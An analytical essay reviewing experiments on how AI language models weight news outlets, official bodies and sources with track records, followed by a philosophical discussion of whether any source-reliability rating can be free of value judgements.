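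Delay matters less if the existing rules cover the situation. An AI can apply a published rule about unconfirmed reports within seconds of seeing a rumour, and only changing the rule takes time. A change need not take years, since OpenAI's August and October 2026 versions of the Spec came out about ten weeks apart. In an emergency, a builder could change a rule immediately, publish the change and have it expire unless a public review approved it. However, dishonest sources would learn from every published change what they now need to imitate.

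## What current models do with source information

A model has already been trained on billions of pages in which people praise some sources and mock others before its builder applies any rules for weighing sources. Leaving a list of good outlets out of those rules therefore doesn't make the model neutral. In recent experiments, models favoured some sources without being told to, and several could identify which of two sources had the better record but then disregarded that record.

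### Official and popular sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented facts and sources to test which sources models prefer when no real outlet's reputation is involved. They started with tables of details about 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things, then made copies that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. They attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts, and asked 13 open models (models that anyone can download) which detail was right. Both answers were plausible, so the source was nearly the only basis for choosing between them.

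They measured a preference as a change in probability:

preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If that rises to 62% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media account, the model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% baseline removes any preference for the answer itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer because of its position.

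All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution, governments and newspapers, to both kinds of individual, people and social media accounts. Governments ranked first overall and newspapers second. Models also tended to favor the newspaper with the larger circulation and the account with more followers, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage however accurate they are. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

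This ranking resembles the weights that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose by hand, but here nobody had specified any. The order may be sensible on average, since a civil registry is probably more reliable on dates of birth than a random account. But the invented registry had no track record, so the models relied on it because of the kind of source it was.

The test used only English, and the models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Schuster and colleagues also tried adding the option "Can't be answered", which was arguably the right response. Most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2 32B, for example, gave it a probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%, but this fell to 46% when the tables included sources.

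### What a famous name adds

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with real names, run on twelve mostly small models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. In one task, a model saw two news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content should have picked each outlet about half the time. The larger models generally departed furthest from an even split, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets in a similar order.

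Some of the models' preferences seemed to reflect knowledge of each source's expertise. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the one labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was medicine, but only 19% of the time if it was computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Judging a source by topic is better than giving it a single score, although the models did this less with news outlets.

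A model's preference for a source can also depend on how the source is labelled, which is harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown the service's name, but only 53% when shown its X handle, @apfactcheck. A track record belongs to the organisation, so it should count equally under either label once someone has established that both refer to the same source.

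The next experiment used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially, and swapping the names between articles changed them again. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and still selected a right-leaning article when it carried one of those outlets' names.

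Khan and colleagues next told the models not to favour any particular news source. This did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it. The result is discouraging for builders who hope to remove inherited trust by adding a sentence to the instructions, though all twelve models were well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

Nobody has fully explained where the preferences come from. An outlet does not seem to gain trust simply because its name often appears near words of praise. The researchers searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared with it often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less and ranked high. Later training also affects which outlets a model prefers. Two models built from the same version of Meta's Llama, one trained further by Meta and the other by the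 Chinese company DeepSeek, showed markedly different preferences. A builder can therefore change which sources a model trusts without changing the original training text, and perhaps without meaning to.

### Asking models to rate outlets

A simpler way to find out which sources a model trusts is to ask it. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the text of 2,302 English-language news homepages and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

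The AI models rated 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable as unreliable too, depending on the model. They matched NewsGuard less dependably on sites it considers reliable. GPT-4o mini rated 33% of those unreliable, so an "unreliable" rating from it multiplied the odds that NewsGuard also considered the site unreliable by slightly less than 3 at most.

A second comparison used 977 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated. The models matched its verdict on more than 90% of the sites it considered highly credible or not credible. They did worse on the middle group, where GPT-4o mini classified 75% of sites as unreliable and Gemini about half.

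A company that refused on principle to use NewsGuard's ratings might therefore still end up with a model that rates many sites the same way. The models' ratings could come from similar opinions in their training text. They could also come from visible signs of unreliability on the sites themselves, since the models' explanations included words like "sensationalism" and "conspiracy". The experiment can't separate the two explanations because Loru and colleagues showed the models the homepages.

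The disagreements had a political pattern. Among sites that NewsGuard rates reliable, all three models rejected right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Conservatives already accuse NewsGuard of treating them unfairly, and the models were harsher on conservative outlets than NewsGuard was. NewsGuard's ratings can be wrong, so this doesn't show whether the models or NewsGuard judged those sites correctly. But it suggests that a builder can't avoid the dispute over NewsGuard's politics by letting the model judge sources instead.

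Asking a model which sources it trusts is also unreliable because its answer may not match its behaviour, so an auditor has to observe its choices. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. Of 195 comparisons, 139 showed a stronger preference in the same direction, but 38 showed a significant preference in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 Mini favoured sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but sources with more followers when it had to choose between articles.

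### When the effect depends on the argument

Even watching a model's choices can mislead an auditor who tests only one subject. Loi followed his exploratory test with a larger, preregistered study and collected 2,976 usable ratings. Five chat models and a separate evaluation system called Jev rated the strength of six short arguments about American AI policy, Germany's debt brake and Swiss nuclear power. Each rating came from a fresh request, so earlier answers couldn't affect it.

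Loi gave each pair of opposing arguments to the same two sources. If a model simply liked one organisation more, that organisation should have gained about the same amount on both arguments. If one argument was better written, it should have scored higher under both names. Neither explanation allows the gap between the names to change from one argument to the other, but it did in the earlier CODEPINK example, where GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings:

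| | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The two gaps differ by 0.301 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who tested only the civil-rights argument would have concluded that GPT-6 Sol treated the two groups almost alike.

GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each showed a difference of more than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below 0.05 on every pair Loi tested, though he warns that a small difference doesn't prove there is no effect.

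Claude Sonnet 4.5 also treated the far-right German party AfD differently from the Junge Liberale, the youth wing of Germany's FDP, although Loi had placed both on the same side of the debt-brake debate. Loi's preferred explanation, that models mark an argument down when it doesn't fit the supposed author, is therefore incomplete.

Loi collected no ratings of texts without a named source, so his figures don't show whether naming CODEPINK lowered ratings or naming the College Republicans raised them. An earlier study, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), included anonymous texts. According to Loi, it found that four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". In one example, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The reason given in the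 model's output was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government, which concerns the speaker and not the statement the model was asked to assess.

A builder can't correct this kind of trust by adding a few points to the rating of every source the model undervalues. The correction would have to vary with the subject and the position, and someone would have to measure it for each combination.

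### The effect of repetition

The preference for official sources was surprisingly easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting one from social media, then added support for the social media version in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
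| Two accounts, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media version in the first and third cases but stayed with the government's version in the second. They responded strongly to an extra copy and hardly at all to an extra account, even though only an extra account could have checked the fact independently. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. Anyone who can get a false claim onto several pages could exploit this.

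The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." That weakened the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables. When one table appeared twice, the copy had to match the probabilities the original model gave when each table appeared once. A second part of the training kept the copy's other answers close to the original's. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts, so the copy couldn't simply memorise which kind of source to favour.

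With an instruction to also consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2, a 78% reduction, when the two kinds of source conflicted. When a government table conflicted with an unsourced one, the effect fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

These are good results for one small model, but the training target was the model's own earlier preferences, so the model learned to keep its inherited trust in sources when somebody repeats a claim. If the government agency was usually wrong, this training would make the model more likely to keep believing it. The researchers acknowledge that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They also point out that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment, though this would be harder on the web, where repeated claims are worded differently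 and sometimes come from people who did check them.

### Recognising a good record without using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested how 13 models use sources' track records, with 500 invented scenarios. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases, and the other in four of eight.

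The researchers asked two questions in separate conversations. The first was which observer had the better record. The second was which location the evidence supported better. They then exchanged the two records, left everything else alone and asked again. The measure is

swap effect = P(chooses B when B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B when A's source has it)

A model that always sides with the better record scores 100 points. One that makes the same choices whoever has the better record scores 0. These are the results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column gives the size of the shift when the researchers changed which report came first in the text:

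| Model | Identifies the better record | Swap effect | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 8 |

All seven models could almost always say which source had the better record, but only some acted on it. The order of the paragraphs affected Qwen3.5-27B far more than the records did.

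The first column may make some models look better than they are. When both observers had equally good or equally bad records, Qwen3.5-27B never identified the records as equal. In a separate test, it recalled both observers' exact scores only about 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues checked whether misreading the records explained its choices by counting only the scenarios in which it had identified the better record both times. Its swap effect was still 0.7 points.

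A model can score low without making a mistake. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, the better observer is 80% reliable and the other 50%, so only the better observer's report counts as evidence. If nothing else favoured either location, a model should follow the better observer every time. But the scenarios also included a trusted record of the situation two hours before the disputed events. Choosing the earlier location could be reasonable on the assumption that binders rarely move, and Zhang and colleagues didn't mark either answer as correct. That assumption doesn't justify the effect of paragraph order on a model's answers.

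The models also differed in how they treated copies. GPT-5.4 almost ignored track records, but its choices shifted by 75 points when a second report was based on separate original evidence instead of the same evidence as the first. The shift was 42 points for GPT-6 Sol and 27 for Claude Opus 4.7. Repeating a report moved GPT-5.4 by only 3 points, but it moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 and GPT-6 Sol by 23, in opposite directions. So the model that used track records most consistently was not the best at ignoring repetition.

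Settings may explain part of the spread. The open models, including all the Qwen ones, answered without reasoning first, while models such as GPT-6 Sol used their companies' own settings. That can't explain the 94-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol unless their settings differed a great deal.

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, found a related weakness in a test that did have right answers. They gave seven open models a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite forecasts. In some cases they marked one of the two as unreliable, either by noting that the observations were incomplete or corrupted or by removing half the numbers, and the other was always right. The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than these signs of unreliability. They could also rely too much on an outside tool's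 forecast when it contradicted the data they were given. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models.

### Giving a model a rule

If a model can identify the better record, perhaps it only needs someone to tell it that the record matters. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models, adding different material just before the question. These are the swap effects across all 500 scenarios:

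| Added material | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports were independent, and when the events happened. The model was also not to count repeated reports as separate support or decide by the order of the text alone. Although the rule contained no formula or hint about the answer, it added 39 points for one of the larger models and 47 for the other. All three models still answered correctly every time when the scenario included a trusted check that settled the question, so the rule hadn't made them worse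 at easy cases.

The smallest model hardly changed its use of records, but it became more responsive to whether reports were independent. As a side effect of the rule, Qwen3.5-27B gave less weight to when events happened than it had with the organised facts alone. A builder who adds a rule about one kind of evidence should therefore check whether it changes how the model uses other kinds. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the rule on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.8-27B, which had the most room to improve among the newer models.

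This successful instruction differed from the one Khan and colleagues used, which failed to stop models favouring certain news outlets. Theirs told models to disregard something they had learned, without giving them anything to use in its place. The same researchers got much better results when they told models what to prioritise. When choosing between sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest 48% of the time with no guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. Telling it to prioritise delivery time raised its choice of the fastest seller from 54% to 69%.

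That is encouraging for procedural trust, since it gives a model information it can use. However, the Amazon sellers were mostly unknown and Zhang and colleagues' observers were fictional, so neither test had much inherited trust to overcome. A harder test would give the four-out-of-eight record to a famous newspaper and the seven-out-of-eight record to an unknown website. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score with invented observers doesn't show which source it would rely on in that test.

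Until someone runs that test, it is safer not to let the model weight the sources. A separate program can calculate each source's weight from its record, as RA-RAG calculates reliability from agreement, and the model can read the documents with the names removed. The model then can't favour a source by name, though it may still favour a familiar style or political position. Removing names also removes the evidence about a speaker's interests that Loi wants to keep. A builder could restore some of that evidence by describing the interests without naming the speaker, but if the speaker is a head of government, the description would come close to identifying them.

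## Can any reliability rating be free of value judgements?

A separate program that weights sources by their track records keeps a language model's preferences among sources out of the calculation. But the programmer still decides which claims to check, how to mark them and what score is good enough. Critics argue that these decisions reflect the programmer's values, so a calculated rating is as much an opinion as a list of approved newspapers.

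How far the critics are right depends on how neutral a rating has to be. A fully neutral rating would not depend on any judgement about what matters. A weaker aim is a rating that doesn't depend on the builder's opinion of any particular source, and that uses only choices that people who favour different sources could all accept. Several of the critics' arguments rule out full neutrality but not the weaker aim.

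### The answer key comes from sources too

To check a newspaper's claims about unemployment, a builder needs the real unemployment figures. Those come from a statistics office, which is also a source, and the builder's reasons for trusting it probably come from still other sources. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm called the general difficulty the problem of the criterion. People need a reliable method to find out which claims are true, but they need to know some true claims to find out which methods are reliable. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* raises the same objection to AI systems that detect misinformation. The philosopher William Alston argued that the same circularity affects even eyesight, because every check on whether the senses are reliable uses the senses.

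The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who has never tested her petrol gauge. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After a month the gauge has a perfect record, but she has learned nothing about whether it is accurate. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. An AI would do the same if it checked a news agency's stories against an answer key that came from the agency itself, perhaps through newspapers that had reprinted its reports.

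Even a key that someone compiled honestly will favour sources that share its mistakes. Take a key that is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. A source that copies the key scores 100%, while a source that is always right scores only 90%. A source that is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the key's, matches it on

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of questions. If the builder knows the key's error rate, the calculation also works backwards, since (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 gives 80% again. Applied to the copier, the same correction gives an accuracy of 112.5%, which is impossible and so a useful warning that the copier and the key share their errors. But a builder seldom knows the key's error rate.

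The standard for a good answer can also favour some sources. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* considers using research on research quality to decide which findings an AI should trust. It warns that general requirements, such as replicability in other laboratories, may undervalue work designed for one setting or done without expensive equipment.

The usual reply is that some circular tests can reveal an error. The driver's test of her gauge could not have failed, but comparing the gauge with the amount of petrol she pumps in could easily show that it is wrong. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that an outsider can judge. Car repair is obvious in this sense, because anyone can see whether the car starts afterwards. Outsiders can't judge particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and outsiders can see whether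 reactors work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this kind of link indirect calibration.

A builder could begin the answer key with results such as whether it rained or whether a company went bankrupt, and admit a statistics office or a journal only after it had done well on them. People who agree about little else mostly accept such results. Chisholm's circle still means that every answer key rests on some assumption. But the same is true of a builder's personal list of good newspapers, so the circle is no reason to prefer the list.

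### Which questions to mark

Here are two invented sources, with their accuracy on science and on politics:

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 90% | 70% |
| Politics | 60% | 80% |
| Overall, half science and half politics | 75% | 75% |
| Overall, 60% science and 40% politics | 78% | 74% |
| Overall, 40% science and 60% politics | 72% | 76% |

The two records don't show which mixture of questions is right. A builder who already prefers Source B can add questions about politics until it scores higher, and each of those questions may be fair.

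An AI can avoid calculating an overall score by using the science records for questions about science and the politics records for questions about politics, but somebody still has to sort the questions, and how they do it can reverse the AI's answer. Suppose a user asks whether a vaccine mandate reduced hospital admissions. Source A says yes, Source B says no, they worked independently, and the odds start at 1 to 1. If the question counts as science, A's report multiplies the odds of yes by 9 and B's divides them by about 2.3, so the AI should be 79% sure that the answer is yes. If it counts as politics, A's report multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and B's divides them by 4, so the AI should be only 27% sure.

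A builder can settle this by collecting old questions about mandates that have since been answered and checking which set of records would have predicted the answers better. The builder then relies on a test whose result they don't know in advance, rather than on their own sense of what is "really" political. People who trust Source A and people who trust Source B could both agree to the test beforehand.

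That reply doesn't help anyone who needs a single ranking, for example to decide which sites a search system should visit most often. The builder could weight subjects by how often users ask about them, which would reflect the users' interests instead of the builder's, but popular subjects aren't always important. One mistake about a rare drug reaction may matter more than a thousand about film release dates. A single overall score always includes someone's judgement of how much each kind of mistake matters.

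### Which score to use

Mathematics can rule out some scoring rules, but it can't determine which of the rest to use. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper, but they can rank the same two sources in opposite orders.

Take 30 events, all of which happened. Source A gave every one of them a probability of 0.8. Source B gave 29 of them a probability of 0.999 and the other one 0.000001, or one in a million. Their average penalties are:

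| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Logarithmic penalty (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.46 |

Source B does better on the Brier score because the penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, however confident and wrong it was. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and B's one bad forecast adds 13.8, far more than all 30 of A's forecasts put together.

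Which result is right depends on how a listener will use the forecasts. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on each event and always divides all their money between yes and no in proportion to the forecast. Starting with £1, they would end with about £1.3 million by following A and about £1,000 by following B. The logarithmic penalty is the right measure for this gambler because it tracks how fast their money grows.

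The Brier score suits a different audience, a large group of users who each act once a forecast passes a personal threshold. For a user with a 20% threshold, failing to act when the event happens is four times as bad as acting when it doesn't. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the harms from the two kinds of mistake always add up to 100 points for each user, the average harm from relying on a source's forecasts rises and falls exactly with its Brier score. The logarithmic penalty gives much more weight to users with extreme thresholds, who act on the slightest risk or only when they are almost certain, so choosing a score requires a judgement about whose mistakes count most.

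Even so, this argument is weaker than it looks. If Source B had given the one event a 1% chance, it would have won on both scores. It loses on the logarithmic penalty only if its forecast was below about one in 800. A builder can calculate several proper scores and rank one source above another only when all of them agree. Some close comparisons will then be left unranked, but no proper score will rank a forecaster who is habitually certain and wrong above one who is careful and usually right.

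### How bad each mistake is

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. No hypothesis is ever completely proven, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

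Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. For a listener deciding whether to rely on a claim, it has a simple formula. Relying on the claim is worthwhile if its probability is higher than

cost of wrongly relying on it / (cost of wrongly relying on it + cost of wrongly ignoring it)

If both mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and one source that is right 80% of the time is enough to move a listener from even odds past it. If wrongly calling the drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, the threshold is 99%. Three independent sources of the same quality would bring the listener to 98.5%, so it would take four. Whether to rely on the sources therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be, even though the sources are equally reliable in both cases.

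Douglas traces the history of this argument in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Philosophers had hoped to accept that values influence which ideas scientists think of, while keeping values out of how scientists justify their claims. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers pointed out that values could not be completely excluded from justification either.

One objection is that scientists could report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and so has made the same kind of decision. This answer seems weak against a rating program, which can report that a published formula gave 80% when applied to 100 checked claims. Anyone can repeat that calculation, regardless of how serious they think a mistake would be.

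Rudner's point is stronger one step earlier, because someone had to accept each answer in the key. Imagine 1,000 old claims. Experts are 99% sure whether 400 of them are true and 80% sure about the other 600. A key built from only the 400 would contain about four errors, while a key built from all 1,000 would contain about 124. But the smaller key leaves out the harder questions, and *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that experts tend to reach lasting agreement first on whatever is easiest to answer. To choose between the keys, a builder has to weigh the harm of marking sources wrongly against the harm of never testing them on anything difficult.

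Values also enter when an AI turns probabilities into something people can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by appealing to the form in which they have to communicate their results. Chatbots are in a similar position. A user who asks whether a mushroom is edible doesn't want a precise probability, and a chatbot that answers "yes", "probably" or "I don't know" has used a threshold to choose the word. A search system also applies a threshold when it keeps five documents and discards ten.

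So every blacklist depends on value judgements, and so does any threshold for calling a source "unreliable". But the estimate of how often a source is right can stay the same when the threshold changes, and a builder can publish the two separately. Similarly, Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and that refusing to look at them only left part of the method "scientifically out of control". An AI would meet this standard if it told the user how sure it was about the mushroom, and that it had set a high threshold because a mistake could kill.

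### Judging the judges

The remaining objection is about what the AI believes before it rates anyone. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only an expert in it can recognise another expert. Such a field has no test that an outsider could apply, and no links to other fields that have one. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely examples, and perhaps philosophy too. Other fields come close for a while, as high finance did before the mortgage crash, when its tests were so obscure that outsiders could hardly use them.

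People on a cognitive island aren't helpless. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that you hadn't thought of, and you keep changing your mind after considering them, you have a reason to think that the adviser knows more than you do. But you are using your own judgement to recognise the good arguments. If your judgement is badly wrong, you will admire bad arguments and choose advisers who make you worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and gives three conditions for it:

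1. You rely on other experts to check and reinforce your views.
2. You use your own abilities and beliefs to judge those experts.
3. Nothing independent of your abilities would reveal that you, or the experts you chose, had failed.

Laziness and prejudice aren't among the conditions. Someone who reasons carefully and consults widely can still end up in the trap, and the same is true of a program that applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Suppose an AI is 90% sure of each of five separate views, and all five are false. It meets two new sources. As far as it knows, each is equally likely to be a good source, which is right 80% of the time, or a guesser. One of them affirms all five views and the other denies them all. A good source would affirm any one of the views with probability

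0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

according to the AI, while a guesser would do so with probability 0.5. After five views, the AI should be 88% sure that the source repeating its errors is good, and only 4% sure of the source that was right every time. It will then tend to believe the wrong source about other things too. The AI has made no mistake in its reasoning, and a builder who looked only at its method would find nothing to correct.

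Trusting everyone equally doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen cites computer simulations by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner in which people let everybody influence them instead of choosing sources. This openness helped only if confident people were also more likely to be right. Otherwise, it spread the most deeply entrenched beliefs.

A test that doesn't depend on the AI's opinions does help. If the AI in the example then checks both sources on 20 settled questions, and the one it distrusts gets 16 right while its favourite gets 10, it becomes 64% confident that the distrusted source is good and 8% confident that its favourite is. Nguyen agrees that fields with visible results, and fields linked to them, have safety nets of this kind.

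On a real cognitive island, there are no settled questions to test experts with. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that there is no equivalent of an eye test for moral judgement. Strong conservatives and strong liberals will choose different moral experts, for reasons that depend on the very views they disagree about. Nguyen concludes that no credential for moral experts can be accepted by everyone while such disagreements last. For these questions, the critics are right that even the weaker aim is impossible, as well as full neutrality.

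### How shared evidence wears down a bias

Where settled questions do exist, a mathematical result gives us reason to expect that the builder's starting opinions will matter less and less. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who hold different opinions, watch the same endless stream of events and update by Bayes' rule. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, summarise the theorem as saying that the two people's opinions about the future will converge if they agree on what events are possible.

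QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, but the arithmetic is the same for an outlet that is right 65% of the time. A hostile builder starts as if the outlet had already got one claim right and eight wrong. An admiring builder starts with eight right and one wrong. Both add the same checked claims to their imaginary ones:

| Claims checked | Number right | Hostile builder's estimate | Admiring builder's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
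|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11% | 89% | 78 |
| 20 | 13 | 48% | 72% | 24 |
| 100 | 65 | 61% | 67% | 6 |
| 600 | 390 | 64% | 65% | 1 |

After *n* checked claims the gap is exactly 7/(n + 9), whatever the outlet gets right or wrong, because the two builders started with different imaginary results but added the same real ones. The gap shrinks because the real results soon outnumber the imaginary ones.

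The two observers take longer to agree about everything. QuantEcon also measured the largest difference between the probabilities they would give to any future event. In a simulation, this difference fell from 0.99 at the start to 0.23 after 600 tosses. By then the observers nearly agree about the next toss, but they can still disagree about a finer question, such as whether the long-run share of heads will be slightly above or slightly below 64%.

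The condition about what is possible matters too. If one builder is certain that the outlet is right exactly 60% of the time and the other is certain of exactly 70%, no record will change either one's mind. This is the same problem as a starting weight of zero, which no amount of accuracy can raise.

### Why uncertain reliability can prevent agreement

In the coin example, everyone can see how each toss landed. By contrast, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that two perfectly rational people may read the same endless series of reports and disagree for ever if they never find out which sources were right.

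They explain the idea with a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate for promotion with five papers there will impress her more than one with three. But a candidate with 2,000 would make her begin to doubt what she had heard. When evidence is surprising enough, it changes people's opinion of the source, and they may then learn nothing from it about the claim.

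Their main example can be put in terms of two builders who read thousands of independent reports on whether a minister took a bribe. The first builder starts at 33% that he did and expects 70% of reports to be right. The second starts at 67% and expects 75% to be right. Each also admits a tiny chance that the reports carry no information, in which case any mixture of yes and no is as likely as any other. Here is what they end up believing:

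| Share of reports saying he took a bribe | First builder | Second builder | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 70% | almost 100% | 67% | 33 |
| 75% | 33% | almost 100% | 67 |

When 75% of the reports accuse the minister, the second builder sees exactly what they expected if he was guilty. The first builder expected 70% if he was guilty and 30% if he was innocent. With so many reports, luck can't explain the difference between 70% and 75%, so the first builder decides that the reports are worthless and goes back to 33%. The gap between the two builders never falls below 33 points, however many reports they read and however small their doubts were at the start.

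This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins. Both builders will correctly predict that about 75% of future reports will accuse the minister. But they want to know whether he took the money, and that share can come from good sources and a guilty minister or from worthless sources and an innocent one. An algorithm that estimates reliability from agreement alone has the same problem when it can't tell mostly accurate sources from mostly inaccurate ones.

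*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), an earlier version by the same economists, contains the most encouraging result for procedural trust. If both people are certain that reports are right more than half the time, they will expect to agree eventually, even if they don't know how much more than half, because each can look at which side most reports support in the long run. If they don't rule out that reports are usually wrong, they will almost always keep disagreeing to some extent, and for some starting opinions the shared evidence is certain to push them further apart. The economists suggest that this happened with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, because people who believed in the weapons presumably dismissed inspectors' contrary reports as biased.

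Small doubts about reliability don't always cause lasting disagreement. Whether they do depends on how quickly the probability each person gives a surprise falls as the surprise gets bigger. If it falls as fast as the tails of a bell curve, small doubts leave people close to agreement. The 2016 paper also shows that when the doubts are small enough, people's opinions come close together and stay there for a long time before separating. A real AI will never read infinitely many reports, so it may stay in that period of near agreement.

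For a builder, the table about the outlet and the table about the minister differ in whether anybody marks the answers as right or wrong. Shared marks gradually reduce a prejudice about how reliable a source is, but shared reports without marks may leave it unchanged.

### Neutrality by degree

Every reliability rating depends on some judgement about what matters, so the critics are right that none is completely neutral. But some ratings are more neutral than others, because judgements differ in how much they decide and in how many people could accept them. A builder who puts their favourite newspaper on a closed list has decided the result. They decide much less if they require that all newspapers answer the same questions, that honest forecasts get the best expected score and that no source starts at zero. They usually can't tell in advance who will benefit from those rules.

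People who trust opposite sources can share thin commitments like these. The hostile builder and the admiring builder will never agree on whether the outlet belongs on an approved list, but both could agree to check 600 of its claims. These commitments include valuing accuracy, but anybody who asks a factual question already seems to value it.

Even thin commitments make claims that some people would reject. Someone who believes that most news sources usually lie, for example, won't accept the assumption that reports are right more often than wrong. Loi concedes that the rules of the epistemic constitution also make some substantive claims, such as the claim about costly statements, though these remain open to dispute.

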